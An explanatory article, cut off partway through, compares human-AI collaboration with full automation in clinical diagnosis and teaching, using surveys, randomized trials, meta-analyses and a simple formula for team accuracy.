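# Human-AI collaboration and full automation in medicine and education

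## What do collaboration and full automation mean in a clinic or a classroom?

In human-AI collaboration, a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system share a task. The task may be diagnosing or prescribing in medicine, or explaining, marking or teaching a whole lesson in education. In full automation, the system's output takes effect without a person reviewing the individual case. Many arrangements fall between the two.

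Most of the recent systems use large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers train an LLM to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Given a patient's history in ordinary prose, an LLM can list possible diagnoses with reasons for each. It can also produce false statements in the same confident tone, which is a major reason to keep a professional involved.

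Clinical decision support, which is older than LLMs, is any software that advises clinicians on diagnosis, tests or treatment and leaves the decision to them. A simple version checks a new prescription against the patient's other drugs and warns the clinician if two of them interact. Newer versions use an LLM to answer whatever question the clinician types in.

An AI tutor teaches the student directly. It sets a problem, responds to the student's answer with a hint or a correction, and picks the next problem. Earlier tutors followed rules their designers wrote for one subject. A tutor built on an LLM can hold an open conversation. Its designers often instruct it to withhold the finished answer, which an ordinary chatbot will give on request.

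Doctors and students have both taken up AI quickly. The American Medical Association's (AMA) *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that 72% of responding American physicians use at least one AI tool in their practice. (The AMA's headline figure of 81% adds those who were unsure which tools their practice offers.) Much of this use is for reading and paperwork. Some 39% use AI to summarise research and standards of care, while 17% use it to assist with diagnosis. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 British undergraduates and found that 95% use AI in some way and 94% use it for assessed work. eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026) reports that in an American survey, *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), the share of middle school, high school and college students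 using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025.

### From advice on request to acting alone

In the lightest arrangement, the AI gives advice only when the professional asks for it. Clinicians use OpenEvidence this way, asking it questions that it answers from the medical literature. Its monthly active users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About half the queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment. Three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* Similarly, a teacher might ask a chatbot for another way to explain why dividing by a half makes a number bigger, then decide whether to use the suggestion.

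In other settings the software gives an opinion on every case, and it matters whether people see that opinion before or after forming their own. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, distinguish "AI-first" from "AI-follow-up" assistance. In AI-first assistance, the physician sees the case and the software's answer together, as when a program marks suspicious areas on a scan for the physician to verify. In AI-follow-up assistance, the physician commits to a judgment before seeing the software's. In pathology, a program can then point out ambiguous regions that the pathologist may have missed. An essay-marking program can work in either order, showing the teacher a proposed mark before she reads the essay or after she has decided on her own.

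When an AI tool's assessment comes after the professional's own, it can leave the professional with an awkward disagreement. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describe an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Following the tool may lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrules it, she has to document and justify her decision not to take a biopsy, and the patient is harmed if the tool was right. The endocrinologist formally makes the final decision, but overruling the tool takes her much more effort than following it.

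A third possibility is that the AI drafts and the professional approves. In the AMA survey, 19% of physicians said they use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. A teacher can likewise have a chatbot write comments on thirty essays, then read and change them before handing them back. This arrangement has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. But the person now checks text instead of composing it, so the value of the arrangement depends on how carefully they check. A teacher who approves thirty comments in two minutes has in effect automated the feedback. Careful checking takes time, however. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, point out that physicians who are responsible for a text must spend considerable time verifying it even when the draft is good.

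They propose that cheap models sort the incoming documents and messages, stronger models screen them and re-examine the doubtful ones, and human reviewers see only what remains high-risk or unresolved. The intermediate layers are there because a system that passes every suspicion straight to a person soon overwhelms that person with false alarms. The proposal comes without trial data, and two of its three authors work for healthPrecision, a company in the field. A rule that sends some cases to the AI and others to a person is called deferral. In a school, a marking program might score the short answers it can classify with confidence and leave the rest for the teacher. Whether such a system has a human in the loop depends on whether the case went to the AI or to a person.

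Finally, the AI can act alone while people audit the results afterwards. A programme in Utah, for example, lets an AI system renew certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Similarly, an AI tutor might take a student through a unit of algebra, with a teacher reviewing the records afterwards. An audit can reveal a pattern of errors and lead to a correction, but it comes too late for the patients or students already affected.

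Whether a use of AI is collaboration or full automation depends on whose work one has in mind. In the survey by Stephenson and Armstrong, 61% of students had used AI to explain concepts while preparing assessed work. For the student, this is advice on request. But explaining concepts is a teacher's job, and no teacher sees the explanation before the student takes it in, so the teaching is fully automated. Much of the student "use of AI" that surveys record is probably of this kind, whereas the physicians in the AMA survey mostly see the software's output before it reaches the patient.

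### Why a comparison needs three conditions

The best evidence on these arrangements comes from randomized controlled trials (RCTs), which assign people to conditions by chance. When a trial randomly chooses which doctors get the LLM, the two groups tend to be similar in ability and enthusiasm. A difference in results too large to be explained by chance can then be attributed to the LLM.

Trials of teaching use different tests, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. On a test with an average of 60 and an SD of 15, an effect of 0.2 SD is 3 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, that gain moves a student from the middle of the class to above about 58% of it. An effect of 0.5 SD moves the same student above about 69%.

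Suppose a trial finds that doctors working alone diagnose 70% of a set of cases correctly, and that doctors with an AI system diagnose 80%. To know whether collaboration works best, we also need to know how the AI does alone. If it gets 75%, the doctors and the AI are more accurate together than either is alone. If it gets 90%, the doctors still gained 10 points by using the AI, but together they did 10 points worse than the AI alone, and a hospital that cared only about accuracy on those cases would let the AI decide.

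Write H for the average score of the person alone, A for the AI alone and T for the two together. Two different claims then come apart:

- Augmentation: T > H. The person does better with AI than without it.
- Synergy: T > H and T > A. The person with AI also does better than the AI alone.

A trial with only the first two groups of doctors measures T and H, so it can establish augmentation. Without measuring A, it cannot establish synergy, or even that collaboration beats automation (T > A), however many participants it has.

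*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomized trial, published in 2024, in which fifty physicians worked through written cases, half with an LLM and the usual reference materials and half with the usual materials only. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the LLM and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the same cases, the LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The LLM could therefore handle these cases well, but the physicians who had access to it got little of the benefit. Comparing only the two groups of physicians would have made the LLM look nearly useless for diagnosis.

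That result is consistent with a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, of 106 experiments in medicine and elsewhere. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 SD but fell 0.23 SD short of whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. However, in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, pools of diagnoses from physicians and LLMs were more accurate than pools from either source alone. A formula combined those diagnoses, though, which differs from a doctor reading an LLM's advice and deciding how to use it.

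Some studies leave out the AI-alone condition, partly because of how researchers have framed the subject. Xu and colleagues write that because AI cannot guarantee flawless accuracy, fully automated decisions remain problematic in high-risk medicine, and research has therefore treated AI mainly as an aid. The worry about errors is sound, but physicians can't guarantee flawless accuracy either. What matters is which arrangement leads to fewer and less serious mistakes. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* therefore calls for testing the AI alone, people alone and people with AI, and for measuring patient outcomes where relevant.

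In the AI-alone condition of a study with written cases, somebody has already talked to the patient, examined her and decided which findings belong in the summary, so the software does only the last step alone. A high value of A on such cases is good evidence that the software can reason from a prepared summary, but much weaker evidence that it could run a clinic.

In education, the three conditions are a human tutor, an AI tutor, and a human tutor who uses AI. The comparison between tutors uses their students' scores.

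### Friedman's "fundamental theorem"

Biomedical informatics, the field concerned with the use of information in medicine and biology, has a well-known statement of the expectation that people and computers belong together. In *A "Fundamental Theorem" of Biomedical Informatics*, Friedman (2009) proposed that a person working in partnership with an information resource is "better" than the same person unassisted. Friedman wanted to say what the field was for, and held that it was more about people than about technology. In *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era*, Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026) write that the theorem was a deliberate shift of attention from automation to augmentation.

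In the notation above, Friedman's claim is T > H, which doesn't mention the computer alone. Readers have nonetheless come to think it covers the computer alone as well. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, gives the theorem as "human and computer combined will outperform either alone" and observes that recent results, in which AI alone beat people who had access to it, contradict this. The results do contradict that version, but they are consistent with Friedman's claim if the people did better with the AI than without it.

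It is easy to see why people slid from one version to the other. Friedman's picture of the theorem shows a brain plus a computer, and a sum seems as if it should be greater than each of its parts. There was also little practical reason to distinguish the two claims while few programs could do a clinician's reasoning unaided.

Payne and colleagues now openly endorse a stronger claim in their extended theorem, that a health system which keeps learning and "continuously optimizes human-AI collaboration" will do better than either people or AI could separately. Their article is a viewpoint and reports no data. The wording also makes the claim hard to test. If a hospital's doctors and software together did worse than the software alone, a defender could reply that the hospital had not yet optimized the collaboration. Maojo and Kulikowski (2013), in *Note on Friedman's 'what informatics is and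 isn't'*, made a similar complaint about Friedman's original theorem, calling it an intuitive hypothesis too general to prove or falsify. That seems too harsh, because once someone has fixed the task, the people and the score, T > H is an ordinary empirical claim, true in some trials and false in others.

### Better at what?

Friedman meant the theorem to cover education as well as health care, but the word "better" is harder to apply in education. A patient with pneumonia needs the right diagnosis and the right drug, regardless of whether the doctor, the software or both worked them out. A student's essay on the causes of the First World War, however, is of little use once the teacher has marked it. Its purpose was to make the student think, so if a chatbot did the thinking, the student may hand in a better essay but learn less.

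So a score obtained with AI measures what matters in a diagnosis, or comes close, but in a classroom it measures what a student can produce with help. Finding out what the student has learned requires a test without AI. Stephenson and Armstrong urge universities to teach students to use AI to enhance learning rather than outsource it, but students can use the same chatbot for either.

The contrast is less sharp in teaching hospitals, where young doctors treat patients while learning their profession. In the AMA survey, 70% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned that current medical students and residents would lose skills because of AI, while 28% had that concern about themselves. A case study published with the British student survey offers some support for this concern. The Decoder reports that medical students who relied on AI without human feedback performed worst and felt the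 most confident.

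## When can a person and an AI together outperform both?

Average scores show whether a team did better than its members. To see why, we have to look at individual cases. Suppose a doctor and an AI system diagnose the same patients separately, after which the doctor sees the system's answers and makes the final decisions. Every patient belongs to one of four groups, according to who was right at first:

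| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | b | y |
| Doctor wrong | x | both wrong |

The doctor alone scores H = b + y, and the AI alone scores A = b + x.

Now assume that the doctor never changes an answer that the AI agrees with. All the b cases then end up right, and the cases that both got wrong stay wrong. The rest depends on how the doctor handles disagreements, which two rates describe:

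- Acceptance of right advice (r) is how often a doctor who was wrong switches to the AI's correct answer.
- Resistance to wrong advice (s) is how often a doctor who was right keeps that answer against the AI's wrong one.

The team gets a share r of the x cases right and a share s of the y cases, so its accuracy is

T = b + xr + ys

To outperform the AI, T must be greater than b + x, which simplifies to

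ys > x(1 − r)

On the left are the AI's mistakes that the doctor corrects. On the right are the AI's correct answers that the doctor rejects. To outperform the doctor alone, T must be greater than b + y, or

xr > y(1 − s)

Here the AI's advice must change more of the doctor's answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Synergy requires both conditions, while augmentation requires only the second.

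### A worked example

Suppose a doctor and an AI are both right in 65% of cases, only the AI is right in 20%, only the doctor is right in 5%, and both are wrong in the remaining 10%. The AI alone scores 85% and the doctor alone 70%. If the doctor accepts the AI's answer 64% of the time when only the AI is right, and resists it half the time when only the doctor is right, the team scores 65 + 12.8 + 2.5 = 80.3%. This is more than ten points better than the doctor alone, but worse than the AI alone, because the doctor corrects AI mistakes in 2.5% of cases and rejects correct AI answers in 7.2%.

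Better resistance to wrong advice would help less than one might expect. Even if the doctor kept every right answer (s = 1), r would have to exceed 0.75 for the team to beat the AI. At s = 0.5, it would have to exceed 0.875. Augmentation is far easier, since a doctor with no resistance to wrong advice would still do better than before as long as r was above 0.25. We should therefore expect many trials of a strong AI to find that doctors do better with it, but few to find that they beat the AI alone.

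The doctor also has to tell good advice from bad. If the doctor settles disagreements by tossing a coin weighted to favour the AI with probability p, then r = p and s = 1 − p, and the team's score falls between the doctor's and the AI's, whatever p is. To beat both, r + s must be greater than 1, which means the doctor must follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Knowing that the AI scores 85% overall doesn't help the doctor do this, because that number is the same for every patient. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a proof by Peng and colleagues that a rule for combining answers can't, in general, produce synergy if it uses only the two members' overall accuracy.

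### What happens as the AI improves

Suppose that, in every 100 cases, a new version of the AI gets right three of the five that only the doctor had right and four of the ten that both had missed. Now both are right in 68% of cases (b), only the AI in 24% (x), and only the doctor in 2% (y). The AI scores 92% and the doctor still scores 70%. If the doctor accepts right advice and resists wrong advice at the same rates as before, the team scores 84.4%. The AI has improved by seven points and the team by about four. A doctor who resisted all wrong advice would now have to accept 92% of right advice for the team to outperform the AI, and a doctor who settled every disagreement correctly would add only two points to the AI's score.

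The required r rises even if the doctor keeps all of that advantage. If all seven points had come from cases that both used to miss, y would have stayed at 5%, but x would have grown to 27%, raising the required r from 0.75 to 0.81. This is because the AI would be right in more of the cases that the doctor gets wrong, and the doctor might reject any of those new correct answers.

Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, tested five AI systems and eight physicians on 150 invented primary-care consultations in Polish. All five systems gave the wrong leading diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those, every physician who saw the case was wrong too. This hints at how small y may become, but eight cases are very few, and cases that all five systems get wrong are likely to be unusually hard or to have a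 debatable answer key. For deciding who should check an AI's work, I would put more weight on another result. The study comes from the developer of Doctorina, the medical chatbot it was about. Doctorina missed 27 cases, and at least one of the four other models was right in 19 of them, so a second AI might do some of the correcting that people expect from a doctor.

### Does the arithmetic fit real clinicians?

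The formula comes close to the result of an experiment by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources and could change their own. Of the 736 initial answers, both the physician and the LLM were right in 473 cases, only the LLM in 171 and only the physician in 48. The LLM alone was right 87.5% of the time and the physicians alone 70.8%. Both r and s were about 0.64, for which the formula gives a team accuracy of 83.4%. The physicians reached 82.6% after seeing the LLM's answers. The difference is six decisions in which a physician abandoned a correct answer that the LLM had agreed with.

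People do sometimes change agreed answers, and not always for the worse. If the doctor suspects pneumonia and the AI suggests heart failure, the disagreement may lead the doctor to think of a blood clot in the lung, which is what the patient has. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that in any task with more than two possible answers, a team can settle on one that neither member proposed. The formula counts all such cases as errors.

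Campagner and colleagues prove that the two conditions above are necessary and sufficient for synergy when people never change an answer the AI agrees with. If people do change such answers, each condition must hold by a margin larger than the net number of right answers lost that way. The researchers then checked the conditions against seven sets of clinical data, in all of which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and made a final decision. In the table, a "right override" means the clinician kept a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, and a "wrong override" means the clinician kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI was correct.

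| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
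| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

The team outperformed both the clinicians and the AI in three of the seven. These were the only three in which correct overrides outnumbered incorrect ones, and also the only three in which the clinicians were at least as accurate as the AI to begin with.

In the other four datasets, the clinicians failed because they kept most of their wrong answers when the AI was right. They had many more chances to overrule the AI wrongly than rightly, and they took too many of them. Campagner and colleagues instead describe these cases as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. But by their own counts, the clinicians in these datasets kept between 85% and 91% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, which is more than in the colitis and colorectal studies.

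Another reason for caution about these data is that the AI was simulated in five of the seven datasets, so the researchers influenced where it made errors. Real software advised the clinicians only in the X-ray and colorectal studies, both of which showed synergy.

A doctor's r and s can also change with repeated use of the software. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, note that people may accept advice more and more uncritically, grow tired of alerts and ignore them, or gradually learn when the software is reliable. The first raises r and lowers s, the second does the reverse, and the third raises both. Their review found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance addressed such changes in any way. The experiment by Chanda and colleagues took each physician about half an hour, so it can't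 show what r and s would be after a year of daily use.

### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* found that human-AI teams scored, on average, 0.23 standard deviations (SD) below their better member. Its 370 comparisons came from experiments published between 2020 and 2023, and most of the systems in them were not generative AI. For each comparison, the researchers took the team's average score, subtracted the average score of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was higher in that experiment, and divided by the SD. This baseline is demanding, particularly when people and AI are about equally good, because whichever was luckier in that experiment becomes the standard.

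Despite the average loss, human-AI teams tended to outperform both people alone and AI alone when the people were better than the AI, but they tended to do worse than the AI alone when it was better.

The formula suggests why. People who lean towards their own judgment might accept right advice half the time (r = 0.5) and keep 90% of their right answers (s = 0.9). In the worked example, where the AI is stronger, their team scores 79.5% against the AI's 85%. If x and y are swapped, so that the person scores 85% and the AI 70%, the same habits give 85.5%, slightly better than either alone, because people who are usually right lose little by favouring their own judgment.

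Team performance also varied by task, with average losses when teams made decisions and average gains when they created something, such as a piece of text. MIT Sloan's (2024) announcement of the paper also identified creative work as the promising area. A plausible reason is that a decision requires choosing between two answers, while a writer can keep the useful parts of an AI's draft and discard the rest. By this division, diagnosing a patient and grading an essay are decision tasks, while drafting a letter to a patient and planning a lesson are creation tasks.

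In 2025, it was still unclear how much of this applied to LLMs. *Confirmation bias* (2025) noted that the 2024 analysis showed no overall effect in either direction when it covered only the studies from 2022 and 2023. People could therefore still hope that the loss came from older systems and was already disappearing.

The update does not support this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and read the studies, and included only experiments with generative AI. In 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 SD. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the teams did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 SD. Excluding eight experiments with outlying results reduced this gap to 0.20 SD.

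Fewer than one comparison in ten measured the AI alone, so the finding about synergy rests on far fewer comparisons than the total. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any particular hospital. The checks on the AI agents were also small. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different company checked another 30. Still, the two analyses agree on both main results despite sharing almost no studies, so the loss is unlikely to be peculiar to one set of experiments.

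One encouraging result for collaboration in the update is that teams did better, compared with both people alone and the better of the two members alone, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But the formula suggests an explanation. It describes a person and an AI who both answer the same question, and if each instead does the part they are better at, there are fewer disagreements to settle wrongly.

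Some physicians have drawn a stronger conclusion from the 2024 results. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), Emanuel and colleagues argue in *JAMA* that AI alone will probably soon give better care than physicians who supervise it in five kinds of mental work, including diagnosis and prescribing. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Two of the group's four members have commercial interests in autonomous care. The meta-analysis supports part of their argument, since it suggests that adding a person to a stronger AI usually reduces accuracy. But this result averages over the different ways people used the AI's advice, and some teams do better. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order, starting from a standard ordering algorithm's recommendation. When an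 LLM also helped them, they scored about 10% higher than whichever scored better, people without the LLM or the LLM without people.

### What a person can add

If the person is never right when the AI is wrong, the team can't outperform the AI, however well it handles disagreements. So what could a doctor or a teacher get right that the AI gets wrong?

A person and an AI together can most obviously outperform both when the person has information that the AI lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula might predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Researchers still call these "broken leg" cases. A doctor may know that a patient never takes the tablets on the medication list, and a teacher may know that a student was up all night with a sick brother. Experiments with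 written cases remove nearly all of this advantage, because the person and the AI read the same text. They may therefore underestimate how much a doctor who has the patient in the room can add. The advantage also disappears once the AI is given the same information.

People and AI can also make different mistakes with the same information. If two diagnosticians are each right 80% of the time but fail on the same patients, x and y are both zero and neither can help the other. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* measured this overlap for five LLMs released by early 2024, counting a diagnostician as right if the correct diagnosis was anywhere on a list of up to five. The models missed it in 34% to 54% of cases, and a single physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed. For the model with the fewest misses, this gives a y of about 10%, twice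 the figure in the worked example. With current models, y would probably be lower.

Working together can destroy this independence. If a doctor doesn't hear a heart murmur and leaves it out of the summary given to the AI, the AI is likely to miss the diagnosis for the same reason. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the related point that an AI may contribute little information that is independent of the person's.

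Finally, a person may know when to distrust the AI. This does not make y larger, but without it the person can't make use of y. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) isolated its effect by giving people advice from several AIs that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People outperformed both the AI and their own unaided score more often when the separation was better. Each 0.1 increase in the chance that a right answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one went with about two more percentage points of accuracy relative to the better of the person and the AI alone. So a developer can improve a team without making the AI more accurate. A deferral rule could also use the AI's stated confidence.

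### Why the formula fits teaching badly

Some of a teacher's work resembles medical diagnosis. When a student writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, a teacher and an AI can each judge what mistake the student made, and either can be wrong. The formula applies to these judgments, and to marking short answers, much as it does in a clinic.

The formula does not cover what happens after the diagnosis. Suppose a human tutor and an AI both correctly see that a student has added the tops and the bottoms of the fractions. This is a b case, so by the formula neither has anything to add to the other. But a tutor also affects how hard the student tries. The student may work through ten more problems for a teacher who will ask about them tomorrow, but quit a program that sets the same ten. The tutor and the AI could therefore teach more together than b + x + y would allow, if the AI supplied the practice and the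 tutor kept the student at it. They could also teach less than either alone, for example if the tutor stopped paying attention because the AI was there.

A student who copies every correct answer from a chatbot has an r of 1 but may learn nothing. A student's problems also build on each other, unlike the cases of separate patients, so someone who gives up on fractions in October will struggle with algebra in March. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

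## Do doctors using AI decide better than AI alone?

In most studies that tested doctors alone, AI alone and the two together, doctors decided better with AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone. Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases. Studies in working clinics have compared clinicians who had AI with clinicians who didn't, but not with AI alone.

### The first trials, with GPT-4

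Much of the recent research responds to the trial, mentioned earlier, in which fifty physicians got little benefit from an LLM that did very well alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave the physicians, about half of them still in training, an hour to work through up to six cases. The cases described real patients but had never been published, so they could not have been in the training data of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored each part without knowing whose answer it was. The median score was 92% for GPT-4 alone, 76% for physicians using it and 74% for physicians without it.

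These scores are marks for written reasoning, so 92% is not the share of patients that GPT-4 diagnosed correctly. Blank answers earned no marks, and a physician with about nine minutes per case is more likely to leave blanks than an LLM is. For the AI-alone condition, the researchers also refined GPT-4's instructions over several attempts, whereas the physicians wrote their own, and 58% of them used chatbots less than once a month or never. Better instructions may therefore explain some of the gap between 76% and 92%, as Goh and colleagues suggest. They propose training physicians to write better instructions or building good ones into hospital software. But the trial didn't test that explanation or any other, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out. The review also warns that the result doesn't prove GPT-4 made no difference to the physicians. The margin of error ran from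 4 points worse to 8 points better, so a modest benefit is possible.

The same group then turned from diagnosis to treatment, where there is often no single right answer. If a scan happens to show a two-centimetre nodule in the upper lung, the best course may be an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to come back, but only repeat scans for one who has little time left to live. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 physicians up to five cases of this kind, and expert panels drew up long lists of answers that deserved credit. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, physicians without it 35.7% and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. (The percentages are low because the lists were long, and don't imply bad care.)

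This time GPT-4 clearly helped the physicians, but there is no sign that physicians using it did better than GPT-4 alone. The second finding is weaker because it rests on 25 answers from GPT-4, with a margin of error of about eight points in either direction. The scoring also favoured long answers, because graders gave points for good suggestions and took none away for bad ones.

*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) lists the task, the available information, the scoring and the way physicians used the chatbot as possible reasons why GPT-4 helped with treatment but not with diagnosis. The two trials can't separate these reasons. The scoring seems a good candidate, because a physician can add GPT-4's suggestion to a treatment plan without giving up any of her own, but has to abandon her final diagnosis to accept GPT-4's. The physicians with GPT-4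 also spent about two minutes longer on each treatment case than those without it, so they may simply have thought harder.

### Who should go first?

Physicians in the diagnostic trial may have got little from GPT-4 because they used it badly. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether a better way of working together would help, using 70 physicians and the same six cases and scoring. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to act as a colleague in a case discussion. The physician and GPT-4 each analysed the case. GPT-4 then produced a table showing who had proposed each diagnosis, with comments on the evidence for and against it. The physician could question GPT-4 before submitting a final answer. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to see GPT-4's analysis either before or after writing their own.

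Physicians who saw GPT-4's analysis first scored 85%, those who saw it second scored 82%, and those with conventional resources scored 75%. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, with a median of about 90%. The difference between seeing the analysis first and seeing it second wasn't statistically significant, nor was the difference between the physicians who saw it and GPT-4 alone. But the researchers had designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference between the two orders, and they scored only 30 of GPT-4's own answers, so they could easily have missed smaller differences. The trial therefore doesn't establish that physicians using GPT-4 did as well as GPT-4 alone, and it gives no sign that they did better.

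Order mattered more for the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that would affect a patient. Physicians who saw GPT-4's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on these than those who saw it second. When physicians saw it second, the analysis raised their score in 52 cases, lowered it in 12 and left it unchanged in 83. Everett and colleagues suspect that advice is more persuasive before a physician has made up her mind. Being easily persuaded helped here because the AI was accurate on these cases, but it would do harm with a weaker AI, which is the usual worry about automation bias.

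The physicians' answers also influenced GPT-4's. In the second-opinion condition, physicians pasted in their own answers along with the case, and GPT-4 was instructed to disregard them while forming its view, but it often failed to. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the prompt contained them, but only 3% when it did not. This influence makes the second opinion less useful, and developers could avoid it by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's.

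The new design may not explain the whole improvement, from a gain of two points in the earlier trial to seven to ten points here. Only 8% of the physicians were new to generative AI this time, against 32% before. The 75% also comes from the first answers of the physicians who later revised them with GPT-4's help. People sometimes improve an answer just by looking at it again, and no group in the trial took a second look without AI, so some of the gain may have come from the second look itself.

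### Keeping the opinions apart

Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Physician input improves generative artificial intelligence models' diagnostic performance*, tested whether physicians and LLMs could improve each other's diagnoses. They gave five LLMs and a group of physicians in training 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. The physicians diagnosed more accurately after seeing the list of diagnoses from the best model, OpenAI's o1. When the researchers gave physicians' lists to the LLMs, a single physician's list sometimes helped an LLM and sometimes made it worse, but the combined lists of several physicians consistently made the LLMs more accurate.

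So the physicians, between them, had noticed things in the text that the LLMs missed. The result also fits GPT-4's deference in the trial by Everett and colleagues. An LLM that leans towards whatever it is shown will copy one physician's mistake, but several physicians are less likely to make the same mistake.

In the Max Planck Institute's study *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, physicians and LLMs separately diagnosed more than 2,000 written cases, and a formula merged their diagnoses, so none of them could influence the others. The success of the mixed groups is one of the few clear cases of synergy in medical diagnosis. It is less clear how hospitals would use the method, since they can rarely spare several physicians for one patient.

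The results also depend on which physicians take part. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested PULSE, an LLM-based system that searches the medical literature, on 82 reports of uncommon hormonal diseases. Its first diagnosis was right in 57% of cases. Eight junior specialists averaged 35% and eight physicians in training 23%. A single senior specialist got 66%, though chance could explain the lead over PULSE. Still, most trials of this kind recruit generalists and trainees, so they show little about what experts could add in their own fields.

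Five of the junior specialists diagnosed the cases again after reading PULSE's answers, and all five improved. When a junior specialist had been wrong and PULSE had given a different answer, the specialist corrected the mistake 35% to 47% of the time.

### Scoring plans by the harm they could do

Accuracy scores give a harmless misdiagnosis the same weight as a fatal one. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) built a test that weights errors by their possible harm. They started from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary-care doctor sends a specialist a question about a patient and the specialist answers from the records. Physicians selected promising cases and changed details that might identify the patient. Specialists then checked the cases and the recommended answers, leaving ten cases in each of ten specialties.

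To score free-text plans, the researchers needed a value for every action a plan might contain. Eight LLMs proposed 17,278 good and bad actions for the 100 cases, and physicians used software to merge these into 4,249. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could cause severe harm. Ratings of 8 and 2 indicate moderate harm, 7 and 3 mild harm, and 4 to 6 no harm either way. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

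Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. An LLM matches each plan against the list of actions, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Two numbers then describe the plan. Precision (P) is the weighted share of its recommendations that the experts approved, and recall (R) is the weighted share of the necessary actions that it included. The final score combines them:

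F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, a patient might need three actions, where omitting the first would risk severe harm, the second moderate harm and the third mild harm. The weights of the three actions add up to 33. A plan with only the second and third actions contains nothing wrong, so P is 100%, but the weights of those two add up to only 9, so R is 9/33, or 27%, and the plan scores 43%.

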